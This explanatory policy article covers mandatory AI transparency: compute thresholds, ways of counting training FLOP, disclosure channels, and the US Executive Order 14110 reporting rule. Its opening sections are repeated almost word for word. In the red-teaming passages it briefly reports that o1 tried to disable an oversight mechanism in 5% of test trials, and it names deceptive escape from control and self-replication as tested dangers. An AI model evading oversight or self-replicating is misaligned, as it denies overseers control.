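# Mandatory Transparency and Cybersecurity Disclosure for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters

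## What developers and cluster operators can be required to report

Mandatory transparency for artificial intelligence (AI) legally requires the companies that build the most capable AI models, and some companies that run the computers behind them, to tell a government or the public what they are building, how they test and protect it, and what goes wrong. The United States government issued its first reporting order in October 2023. The European Union followed with its AI Act of 2024, and several US states have since passed their own laws.

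The models discussed here are foundation models, large systems that developers train on text, code and often images and that serve many purposes, from chatbots to programming. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training data well. It takes place on a computing cluster, a large set of AI chips joined by a fast network to train one model together. Most of the laws define which models they cover by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". US state laws reserve the term "frontier model" for models above 10^26 FLOP.

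### Why governments want the information

A developer learns what its model can do, how it performed in tests for dangerous capabilities and whether an intruder has reached its servers. Outsiders often learn these things only if the developer tells them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that, until recently, governments learned of a new leading model when the company announced it or chose to notify them. Nobody had a systematic way to identify risky capabilities before release.

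Voluntary publication left large gaps. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, drew on an index that scored 14 major developers on what they made public in 2024. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for safeguards against those risks and 15% for the effects of the models in use. These scores predate the European and state reporting duties.

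Governments need the missing information to understand the AI systems they buy, to learn which precautions companies already take before legislating for more, and to decide where to send their few investigators.

### Four kinds of duty

The simplest duty is to notify the authorities. Developers report that they are about to carry out a large training run, and operators report that they have a large cluster. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimates that a developer knows a model will cross a legal threshold one to three weeks before the main training run begins. It proposes a first notice when the company commits its chips, with fuller filings once training ends and again once the model is final. The first notice can contain little about danger, because the model does not exist yet, but it gives an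 authority time to prepare its own tests. Notices about clusters, whose capacity is measured in FLOP per second, help a regulator check developers' reports, because a register of large clusters shows who could carry out a large run without declaring it.

Disclosure of security measures is mostly about the weights, because anyone who copies them has the model without having paid to train it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) explains that a developer can no longer monitor use, update safeguards or revoke access once a copy is outside its control. The paper is discussing weights that a company publishes on purpose, but theft has the same effect. It also cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. A company might describe its controls one by one or give a grade, such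 as one of the five security levels defined by RAND, a US research institute. In September 2024, Belfield wrote that no company had reached the third level, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee.

A third duty covers test results. Developers measure how well a model performs dangerous tasks, such as finding flaws in software. They also use red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model do harmful things or to defeat its safeguards. Readers can easily misread a result if they don't know how the test was set up. For example, Bommasani and colleagues quote OpenAI's finding that its o1 model tried to disable an oversight mechanism 5% of the time. That figure applies only to trials in which the testers had led the model to believe that it was being watched and would be shut down for pursuing its goal. For an outside test, readers also need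 to know how long the testers had, how much access they had and who paid them.

A law that requires incident reports has to specify which events count, what a report must contain, who must send it and who may read it. Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a narrow list of harms, because broad criteria in other fields have buried important reports among trivial ones. They also warn of under-reporting, which researchers have found even where the law requires reports, as with vaccine reactions. One remedy comes from aviation, where the US space agency NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the aviation regulator so that people have less to fear from reporting. Reporting rules also miss incidents that the company itself fails to notice.

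### Publication, confidential filing and independent audit

Developers and cluster operators can be required to disclose the same information to the public, only to an agency, or to an outside examiner, and how much detail they can include depends on who receives it.

Bommasani and colleagues favour publication for many purposes because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harm, and governments have limited staff. A published safety policy also lets employees and rivals check the company's conduct against it. But the company writes the policy itself, and if a test is missing from it, an outsider cannot tell whether the test went badly or never took place. In the United States, publication duties are also subject to constitutional protections for speech. Courts are more likely to uphold a compelled statement if it is factual and uncontroversial than if it is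 highly subjective, so requiring a company to publish a count of operations is legally safer than requiring its opinion of its own risks.

A confidential filing can include trade secrets, unrepaired flaws and test results that could serve as instructions for misuse. But it is still the company's own account, and the public has to trust the agency to read and understand it. Holding such filings also makes the agency a target for theft. Bommasani and colleagues call the risk of these filings small, but they assume that the government can keep its own systems secure.

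In an independent audit, someone outside the company examines the evidence. An auditor with access to logs and staff can discover that a company skipped a test it claims to have run, or never switched on a safeguard it promised. How much an audit proves depends on the auditor's access and independence and on agreed methods, which are still new. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged in its guidelines on the duties of general-purpose AI providers that external model evaluation was still developing and that its methods might at first be inconsistent.

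The choice of channel matters most for security information. If a developer publishes that it encrypts its weights in storage but not while the chips are using them, or that 200 employees can copy them, a thief could use those details to plan a theft. A regulator needs the same details to judge the company's defences. Computer security has a long history of systems that relied on secrecy and failed, and Bommasani and colleagues think companies can safely publish general information about risks. Specific weaknesses should go first to the people who can fix them. On that reasoning, a company would publish the kinds of security controls it has, report the details to the regulator, and let an auditor check both.

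### How to count training compute

For many language models a developer can estimate training compute with one multiplication, which the European Commission includes in its guidelines:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, which are the words or pieces of words the model trains on. The six is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. To process a token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to correct the parameters takes about four more operations.

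Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold and below the US one. Erben and colleagues put a real model of similar size, with 405 billion parameters, at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens comes to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, above both thresholds.

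A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time in seconds and the share of peak speed the chips achieve. Erben and colleagues say that share is usually 20% to 60%. At 40%, a cluster of 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP per second, would need about 64 days for the first example. A cluster of 100,000 such chips could finish the second in about 35 days. Because the two methods draw on different records, Erben and colleagues want companies to report both figures, so that a mismatch prompts questions.

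Neither method is exact, and the European Commission accepts estimates within 30%. With an error of that size, the first example would still be well above the EU threshold, but the second could be on either side of the US threshold. The short formula also assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Many large models are sparse and use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and Erben and colleagues would count only those active parameters. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its total would fall to 1.2 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold.

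The total also depends on which operations count. Developers often train a model partly on synthetic data, which is text generated by another model. The European Commission counts the operations used to generate this data if the data are not public, even for samples the developer discards, so a company that generates 100 samples and keeps 10 counts the operations for all 100. The Commission excludes red-teaming, other purely diagnostic tests, and failed experiments whose results the company discards. Erben and colleagues would have excluded synthetic data as well, arguing that an auditor would struggle to trace which model generated a given text, though they acknowledged that the AI Act's preamble mentions synthetic data.

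### Compute as a proxy for capability

The main argument for compute thresholds is that regulators can apply them before a model is trained. Lawmakers care about what a model can do, which nobody can test until it exists, but a company has to settle its compute budget before training starts. I don't find this advantage in the alternatives, since scores on dangerous tasks are available only after training and user numbers only after release.

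## What developers and cluster operators can be required to report

Mandatory transparency rules for artificial intelligence (AI) require the companies that build the most capable AI models, and some companies that run the computers behind them, to tell a government or the public what they are building, how they test and protect it, and what goes wrong. The United States government issued its first reporting order in October 2023. The European Union followed with its AI Act in 2024, and several US states have since passed their own laws.

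The models in question are foundation models, large systems that developers train on text, code and often images and that have many uses, from chatbots to programming. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts its training data well. This long computation runs on a computing cluster, a large set of AI chips joined by a fast network so that they can train one model together. Most of the laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". US state laws use the term "frontier model" only for models above 10^26 FLOP.

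### Why governments want the information

A developer learns what its model can do, how it performed in tests for dangerous abilities and whether an intruder has reached its servers. Outsiders often learn these things only if the developer tells them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reported that, until recently, governments heard of a new leading model when the company announced it or chose to give them notice. Nobody had a systematic way to spot a risky capability before release.

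Voluntary publication left large gaps. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, cites an index that scored 14 major developers on what they had made public as of 2024. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for the safeguards against those risks and 15% for the effects of the models in use. These scores predate the European and state duties, so they reflect what companies chose to disclose.

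Governments need the missing information to understand the AI systems they buy, to learn which precautions companies already take before lawmakers require more, and to decide where to send a small number of investigators.

### Four kinds of duty

The simplest duty is for developers to tell the authorities when they are about to start a large training run, and for operators to tell them when they have a large cluster. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, estimates that a developer knows a model will cross a legal threshold one to three weeks before the main training run begins. It proposes a first notice when the company commits its chips, with fuller filings once training ends and again once the model is final. The first notice can contain little about danger because the model does not exist yet, but it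 gives an authority time to prepare its own tests. Notices about clusters, whose capacity is measured in FLOP per second, provide a cross-check because a regulator with a register of large clusters knows who could carry out a large run without declaring it.

Disclosure of security measures is mostly about the weights, because anyone who copies them has the model without having paid to train it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) explains that a developer can no longer monitor use, update safeguards or revoke access once a copy is outside its control. The paper discusses weights that a company publishes on purpose, but theft has the same effect. It also cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. A company might describe its security controls one by one or give an overall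 grade. RAND, a US research institute, has defined five security levels, and in September 2024 Belfield wrote that no company had reached the third, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee.

Developers can also be required to report test results. They measure how well a model performs dangerous tasks, such as finding flaws in software. They also use red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model do harmful things or defeat its safeguards. Readers can easily misread a result if they don't know how the test was set up. For example, Bommasani and colleagues quote OpenAI's finding that its o1 model tried to disable an oversight mechanism 5% of the time. That figure applies only to trials in which the testers had led the model to believe that somebody was monitoring it and would shut it down if it acted on its goal. For an outside test, readers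 also need to know how long the testers had, how much access they had and who paid them.

A law requiring incident reports has to specify which events count, what a report must contain, who must send it and who may read it. Even then, a company can't report an incident it fails to notice. Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with a narrow list of harms, because broad criteria in other fields have sometimes made important reports hard to find among trivial ones. They also warn of under-reporting, which researchers have found even where the law requires reports, as with reactions to vaccines. One remedy comes from US aviation, where the space agency NASA collects confidential safety reports on the regulator's behalf so that people have less to fear from reporting.

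### Publication, confidential filing and independent audit

Developers and cluster operators can be required to report the same fact to the public, only to an agency, or to an outside examiner. How much detail the report can include depends on who receives it.

Bommasani and colleagues favour publication for many purposes, since citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harm and governments have limited staff. A published safety policy also lets employees and rivals compare the company's conduct with what it wrote. But the company writes the policy itself, and if a test is missing from it, outsiders cannot tell whether the test went badly or never took place. The constitutional protection of speech also limits publication duties in the United States. Courts are more likely to uphold a compelled statement if it is factual and uncontroversial than if it is highly subjective,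 so a duty to publish a count of operations is easier to defend in court than a duty to publish a company's opinion of its own risks.

A confidential filing can include trade secrets, unrepaired flaws and test results that would also serve as instructions for misuse. But it is still the company's own account, and the public has to trust that someone at the agency reads and understands it. The agency's files also become a target for thieves. Bommasani and colleagues call the risk of such filings small, assuming the government can vouch for its own security.

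An independent auditor with access to a company's logs and staff can discover that the company skipped a test it claims to have carried out, or that a promised safeguard was never in operation. How much an audit proves depends on that access, the auditor's independence and agreed methods. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged in its guidelines on the duties of general-purpose AI providers that external model evaluation was still developing and that its methods might at first be inconsistent.

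The choice of channel matters most for security information. To judge a developer's defences, a regulator needs details such as whether the company encrypts its weights while the chips are using them or only in storage, and how many employees can copy them. A thief could use the same details to plan a theft. Bommasani and colleagues draw on computer security to argue that concealment is a poor defence. They think companies can safely publish general information about risks, but should report specific weaknesses first to the people able to repair them. On that reasoning, a company would publish the kinds of security controls it has, file the details with the regulator, and let an auditor check both.

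### How to count training compute

For many language models a developer can estimate training compute with one multiplication, which the European Commission includes in its guidelines:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, which are the words or pieces of words the model trains on. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards through the model to correct the parameters takes about four more.

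Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold and below the US one. Erben and colleagues give a similar figure, about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, for a real model with 405 billion parameters. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, above both thresholds.

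A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time in seconds and the share of peak speed the chips achieve. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for that share. At 40%, a cluster of 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP per second, would need about 64 days for the first example. A cluster of 100,000 such chips could finish the second in about 35 days. Because the two methods draw on different records, Erben and colleagues want companies to report both figures, so that a mismatch prompts questions.

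Neither method is exact, and the European Commission accepts estimates within 30%. An error of that size would leave the first example well above the EU threshold but could put the second on either side of the US threshold. The short formula also assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Sparse models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and Erben and colleagues would count only those. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, its total would fall to 1.2 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold.

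The total also depends on which operations count. Developers often train a model partly on synthetic data, such as text that another model has written. The European Commission counts the operations used to generate such data if the data are not public, even for samples that the developer discards, so a company that generates 100 samples and keeps 10 must count the operations for all 100. The Commission excludes red-teaming, other purely diagnostic tests and failed experiments whose results the company discards. Erben and colleagues would have excluded synthetic data too, partly because an auditor can hardly trace which model wrote a given text, though they acknowledged that the AI Act's preamble mentions it.

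### Compute as a proxy for capability

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, but developers can score it on dangerous tasks only after training and count its users only after release. They have to settle their compute budget before training starts, which is the main argument for compute thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests for dangerous capabilities miss failures nobody has thought of. A compute threshold also spares small companies, because only a developer that can pay for an enormous training run crosses it.

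Training compute is only a rough guide to a model's capability. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models in which larger training runs were associated with better prediction of the next token. Compute also gives some indication of average scores across many tasks, but it does not reliably predict performance on any one task, which is a problem when the concern is a single ability such as breaking into computers.

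A law can be less precise when the duties it imposes are light. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds for duties such as registration, where an unnecessary filing does little harm, but accepts that rules against deploying a model would require carefully weighing costs and benefits. That seems right, and most of the duties described above are light.

The oldest difficulty with a fixed compute threshold is that better data and methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. A model below the threshold today may match one that was above it a few years ago, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's from 10^25 to 10^26, because regulators can examine only so many models and the lower figure would cover too many, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also proposed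 a review twice a year. The EU figure was still 10^25 in September 2026.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, creates another gap. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer counts the operations the larger model uses to generate private training data, but not the operations used to train the larger model, which are usually far more numerous. The smaller model can therefore gain much of the larger model's ability even though its count includes few of the operations that produced that ability.

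The newest difficulty is compute used after training. A model can produce many answers and select the best, or reason at length before it replies, and neither adds to its training total. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) illustrates this with an ability that might require 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but only 10^24 in one that computes longer at the time of use. He gives no measurement for that hundredfold gap, though it is hard to dispute that longer computation can reduce the training needed. He adds that the software around a modest model can turn it into a capable agent by giving it tools and memory. He compared the EU threshold, the revoked US order and Britain's voluntary code, and found no obligation in any of them tied to compute at the time of use.

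None of these critics offers a metric that is available as early as compute. Ansari accepts compute as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, as do Bommasani and colleagues, and *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives it the same role. Legislators have mostly kept compute as a criterion and added others. Some US measures add a test of revenue or spending. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, can assess a model below the compute threshold on other evidence.

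## The first United States reporting duty, October 2023 to January 2025

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of very large AI models and owners of very large computing clusters. An executive order directs federal agencies, so the department needed a statute to make private companies report. The order named the Defense Production Act for this purpose.

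Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that industry could meet national defence needs. Three of its titles remain in effect, according to the Government Accountability Office's testimony *Defense Production Act* (2025). Title I lets the government require companies to fill certain orders ahead of others. Section 4.2 relied instead on Title VII, which the national security law publication Lawfare describes as the source of the Act's authority to gather information.

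Section 705 lets the president obtain reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", a phrase the Commerce Department later quoted in the Federal Register (2024). The power expressly includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. Earlier presidents had delegated this authority to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also administers export controls.

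BIS had used the power for decades. Thea D. Rozman-Kendler, the assistant secretary responsible, told a House subcommittee that the department had carried out more than 60 assessments and 150 surveys in 38 years, on subjects from semiconductors to textiles and healthcare products (Rozman-Kendler, 2024, *Statement of Thea D. Rozman-Kendler*). She cited a 2010 assessment of counterfeit electronics in military equipment, which she said led to Senate hearings and to changes in the law on how the government buys and tests electronics.

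### What section 4.2 required

Section 4.2, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), set out one duty for developers and another for cluster owners. Developers had to report on three subjects:

- their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-teaming, and what they had done in response

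Cluster owners had to report that a cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. The duty applied to individuals as well as companies, and to anyone who acquired, developed or already possessed such a cluster.

The developer's duty applied to "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as broadly useful models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards.

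The order also set numerical thresholds to apply until the Commerce Department issued its own. The department proposed changes to the order's thresholds in September 2024.

| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
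| Cluster capacity | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second |
| Cluster network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster location | A single data centre | No such condition |

Biological sequence data records the order of units such as the letters of DNA or the building blocks of proteins. The threshold for models trained on it was a thousandth of the general one, so far more organisations could reach it. A group with 1,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of that speed, would pass the threshold of 10^23 operations in about three days. Section 4.2 gives no derivation for either threshold, but the lower one makes sense if the fear is that a small specialised model could help someone build a biological weapon.

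### What the government collected before it had a rule

The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reporting. On 26 January 2024 BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Three days later the White House announced that the administration had used the Act to compel developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results" (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order*, 2024). The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) concluded in September that this announcement had referred to the survey.

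Most of what outsiders know about the survey's questions comes from officials and trade associations. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the survey would cover safety testing and models trained with a lot of computing power, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). Rozman-Kendler told Congress that the survey asked developers how they were building advanced models and keeping them safe and secure, and that the department would use the answers to develop standards. She also described it as a survey of cluster providers.

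The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, asked in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) for room to give fuller answers on several points. It wrote that companies' safety frameworks were changing, and that asking whether companies had the right safeguards would often be more suitable than asking about a "pause" in development. It also wanted questions to reflect that outside evaluators supply evidence but seldom decide whether a model is fit for release. The association did not reproduce the questions, but its comments suggest that the first questionnaire asked when a company would stop work and what authority its outside testers had.

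The answers are confidential under the Act. BIS ran the survey once and sent it to companies it had already picked out. A developer that BIS had overlooked had no reason to come forward, and the answers would go out of date with the next generation of models. When BIS proposed a permanent rule in September, it called the survey a pilot in its announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

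### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS published the proposal in the Federal Register on 11 September 2024 and took comments until 11 October. It would have required companies to identify themselves. The duty would have applied to any "covered U.S. person", which meant American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law and their foreign branches, and any individual in the United States. Organisations included universities and research centres as well as businesses.

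Such a person had to notify BIS if they were carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or acquiring a cluster above the capacity and network thresholds, or if they planned to do either within six months. Notices were due by email on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. A notice sent on 15 April, for example, had to cover all plans up to 15 October.

After a company filed its first notice, BIS would send questions, which the company had 30 calendar days to answer. If BIS found a notice or an answer incomplete, the company had 14 days to send a corrected version, and BIS could keep requiring corrections until the filing was complete. If BIS wanted an answer clarified, the company had seven days, though it could ask for more time. A company with nothing further to report had to confirm this every quarter for seven quarters, after which it could stop until it had something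 new to report.

The questions had to cover the three subjects in the executive order and anything else relevant to the models' safety and reliability or to national security. The security questions had to address the physical and digital protection of both the training process and the finished weights. The rule treated theft of the weights as a separate matter from tampering with training, which can change what the model learns.

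The proposal set no deadline for BIS to send its questions and did not let BIS delay a training run while it waited for answers. It also did not require developers to report incidents when they happened. If someone stole a model's weights, BIS could ask about the theft under its general power to raise security concerns, but the developer did not have to report it promptly.

Quarterly notices could also arrive late. If a company decided on 20 July to begin a month-long training run on 1 August, its next notice would be due on 15 October, about six weeks after the run ended. Erben and colleagues later proposed a notice when a company commits its chips, which would have avoided this delay.

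The proposal relied for confidentiality on section 705, which forbids the government to publish survey answers unless the president determines that withholding them would harm the national defence. The proposal set no fine or other penalty for a missed or false report. It would have added a new section to BIS's existing survey regulations, so any penalty would have had to come from those regulations or from the Act.

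BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". Zero was a realistic possibility because BIS thought that 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies reported, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or 83 hours per quarterly report.

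### How large a reportable cluster was

The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second becomes easier to picture as a number of chips. An Nvidia H100, the chip in the earlier examples, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second:

10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips

The rule counted the theoretical maximum. At 40% utilisation, as in the earlier examples, these chips would carry out 4 × 10^19 operations per second, and a training run at the model threshold would take:

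10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A cluster just large enough to be reported could therefore train, in about a month, a model just large enough to be reported. Smaller clusters could train the same model more slowly, in 58 days with 50,000 chips or six months with about 16,000. A list of reported clusters would have shown BIS who could train such a model quickly, but it would have left out many owners who could train one within half a year. To learn of training on those owners' clusters, BIS depended on the developer's own notice.

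The number of chips needed to reach the threshold also depends on how one measures peak speed. The proposal excluded "sparsity", a technique that makes a chip's specified speed higher by skipping some of the arithmetic. It also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, as is usual. But it did not specify how precise the numbers in the calculation had to be, and many chips work faster with less precise numbers. If lower precision doubles a chip's speed, 50,000 chips reach the threshold instead of 100,000.

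The network test was meant to identify machines that work as one. Chips that train a model together have to exchange their results constantly, so slow links make a large collection of machines much less useful for training. Both the order and the proposal required the machines to be "transitively connected", which means that a chain of fast links joins any two of them, even if no direct link does. Raising the speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second would have exempted clusters with links between those speeds. Dropping the single-site condition would have extended the duty to more clusters, because an owner could no longer have avoided it by dividing a cluster between two data centres with a fast enough connection. However, the proposal still referred to "data center networking", and a lawyer could have argued that this did not include a cable between two sites.

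### Comments on burden

The Software & Information Industry Association, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) all told BIS that 333 hours was far too low. The Chamber gave the most concrete reason, which was that a single report would need input from lawyers and from the staff who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, carry out the red-teaming and forecast customers' demand for computing. It also called 333 hours the most that BIS expected of any company, but the figure is actually the lowest average, because it divides 5,000 hours among the largest expected number of companies. Among five companies, the same total would be 1,000 hours each.

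None of the three groups offered an estimate, although their members were better placed than BIS to make one. The Chamber wanted reports once a year, and the other two groups would have accepted twice a year. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer questions instead of 30. A yearly notice covering only the next six months would have left half the year uncovered, so yearly reporting would have required each notice to cover a longer period.

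CCIA and the Chamber had a stronger complaint about clusters already in operation. They could not tell whether an owner had to describe the same cluster again every quarter. The introduction to the proposal said that companies with nothing new to report could file a short notice. But the draft regulation referred to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, and it did not say what an owner should do if they had bought one years before and were still running it.

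The meaning of "training" was also unclear. BIS defined it as any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning after the main run, and CCIA asked for a list of excluded activities. Both CCIA and SIIA recommended the counting principles of the Frontier Model Forum, a body formed by leading developers. The proposal lacked guidance on synthetic data and discarded experiments, which the European Commission later provided for its own rules, so two companies with identical models could have arrived at different compute totals.

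The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) recommended thresholds based on performance instead of the 10^26 compute threshold, since a model trained with less compute can be more dangerous than one trained with more. The think tank added that open-source projects, with informal contributors in many countries, often have no clear owner who could report on the weights. That is a fair point about open-source development, but it mattered less at this threshold because an informal project would need the equivalent of 100,000 chips for a month to reach it.

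### Comments on secrecy and testing

The proposal's weakest practical detail was that companies would report planned training runs by email to an ordinary government address. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, supported the rule as a whole but shared the industry's concern about email. In its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024), METR asked BIS to publish an encryption key so that only authorised staff could read the messages, and to set rules for sharing the information inside and outside the agency.

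The SIIA objected to the common practice of emailing an encrypted attachment and then its password in a second email, since an intruder who gets into the inbox then has both. It suggested a secure portal like one the US cybersecurity agency already ran, with the data kept in an isolated system. All three business groups also wanted clarity on freedom-of-information requests, through which the public can ask for government records. Section 705 already gave the reports strong protection, but BIS could easily have added an explicit exemption.

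METR found a gap in the draft regulation's wording on test results. The executive order named four dangers on which companies had to report any red-teaming they had done: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and spread. BIS repeated this list in its introduction, but the draft regulation itself asked only for results of "relevant" red-teaming, so each company could have decided for itself which tests were relevant. METR wanted BIS to restore the four dangers and refer to draft guidance that the order had told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write.

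METR also caught an error in the draft, which referred to measures taken "to improve performance" on red-team tests. This wording could have reversed the meaning of an answer, because better performance on a test of whether a model can help develop a biological weapon means the model is more dangerous. METR proposed replacing "performance" with "safety".

It suggested specific measures for the questionnaire. For biology, these included accuracy on multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge and the results of "uplift" studies, which compare how well people plan a dangerous task with and without the model. Companies would also state how much time the participants had, how experienced they were and whether the developer had trained the tested model not to refuse harmful requests. For cyberattacks, it suggested reporting the share of 40 professional-level hacking challenges that the model solved.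 For the protection of weights, a company would mark whether it had adopted each measure in all five RAND security levels, which would have given BIS much more information than a general statement that the weights were secure.

The SIIA warned that benchmarks are imperfect proxies, that developers can game them and that the field soon moves on to others. METR also expected its own list to need replacing. Both positions support the proposal's approach of leaving the tests out of the regulation and putting them in a questionnaire that BIS could revise. The CCIA wanted BIS to consult industry before each revision.

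Other groups proposed ways for the government to get information from sources other than company management. Future of Life Institute's *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* called for a confidential channel for workers at the covered companies to write to the government. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposed a voluntary channel for individual staff and third parties. The draft rule let BIS ask companies follow-up questions but did not provide for inspections or for auditors to check the replies, so a disaffected engineer might have been the best available check on a false report.

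### Whether the Act allowed a standing duty

Objections to the legal basis began well before the proposed rule. At a House hearing in December 2023, the Republican committee chair Cathy McMorris Rodgers called Biden's use of the Act inconsistent and concerning, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). By late January, technology lobbyists and conservative activists had joined the opposition, according to an excerpt in AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024). An opening statement in a House hearing record included the question "What does this have to do with defense production?"

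Representative Jay Obernolte put one of the critics' several arguments to Raimondo in June 2024. He said that the Defense Production Act was for securing munitions in wartime, and that these developers had nothing to do with the defence supply chain. Raimondo replied that it was "not tanks and missiles", but that AI, chips, satellites and drones were the modern equivalent. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), written by an opponent of the policy, quotes the exchange.

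Her answer was brief, but the Act is broader than Obernolte suggested. The findings in U.S. Congress' *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950), as later amended, cover preparation for natural disasters and terrorism as well as military conflict. BIS had also used section 705 to survey industries with much weaker military connections than AI. In the proposed rule, BIS gave examples of AI used in military vehicles, intelligence signal processing and cybersecurity software. It argued that the government had to know which models existed and whether they were reliable before the armed forces' suppliers could build on them.

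The Americans for Prosperity Foundation argued instead that the Act exists to remedy shortages of critical goods, and that there was no shortage of AI. But BIS wanted to know how many companies were building such models to decide whether the government needed to stimulate their development, and an agency can hardly show a shortage before it is allowed to count the producers. The shortage argument would carry more weight against an order to produce something than against a survey.

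The part of section 705 that BIS quoted requires that the information be "necessary or appropriate" for carrying out the Act. It does not mention an emergency, although the foundation repeated its argument that AI was not one when it called for BIS to withdraw the rule. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that studies regulation, noted that much of the executive order stemmed from worries about matters such as discrimination and lost jobs. Those matters have little to do with defence, but section 4.2 did not require reporting on them.

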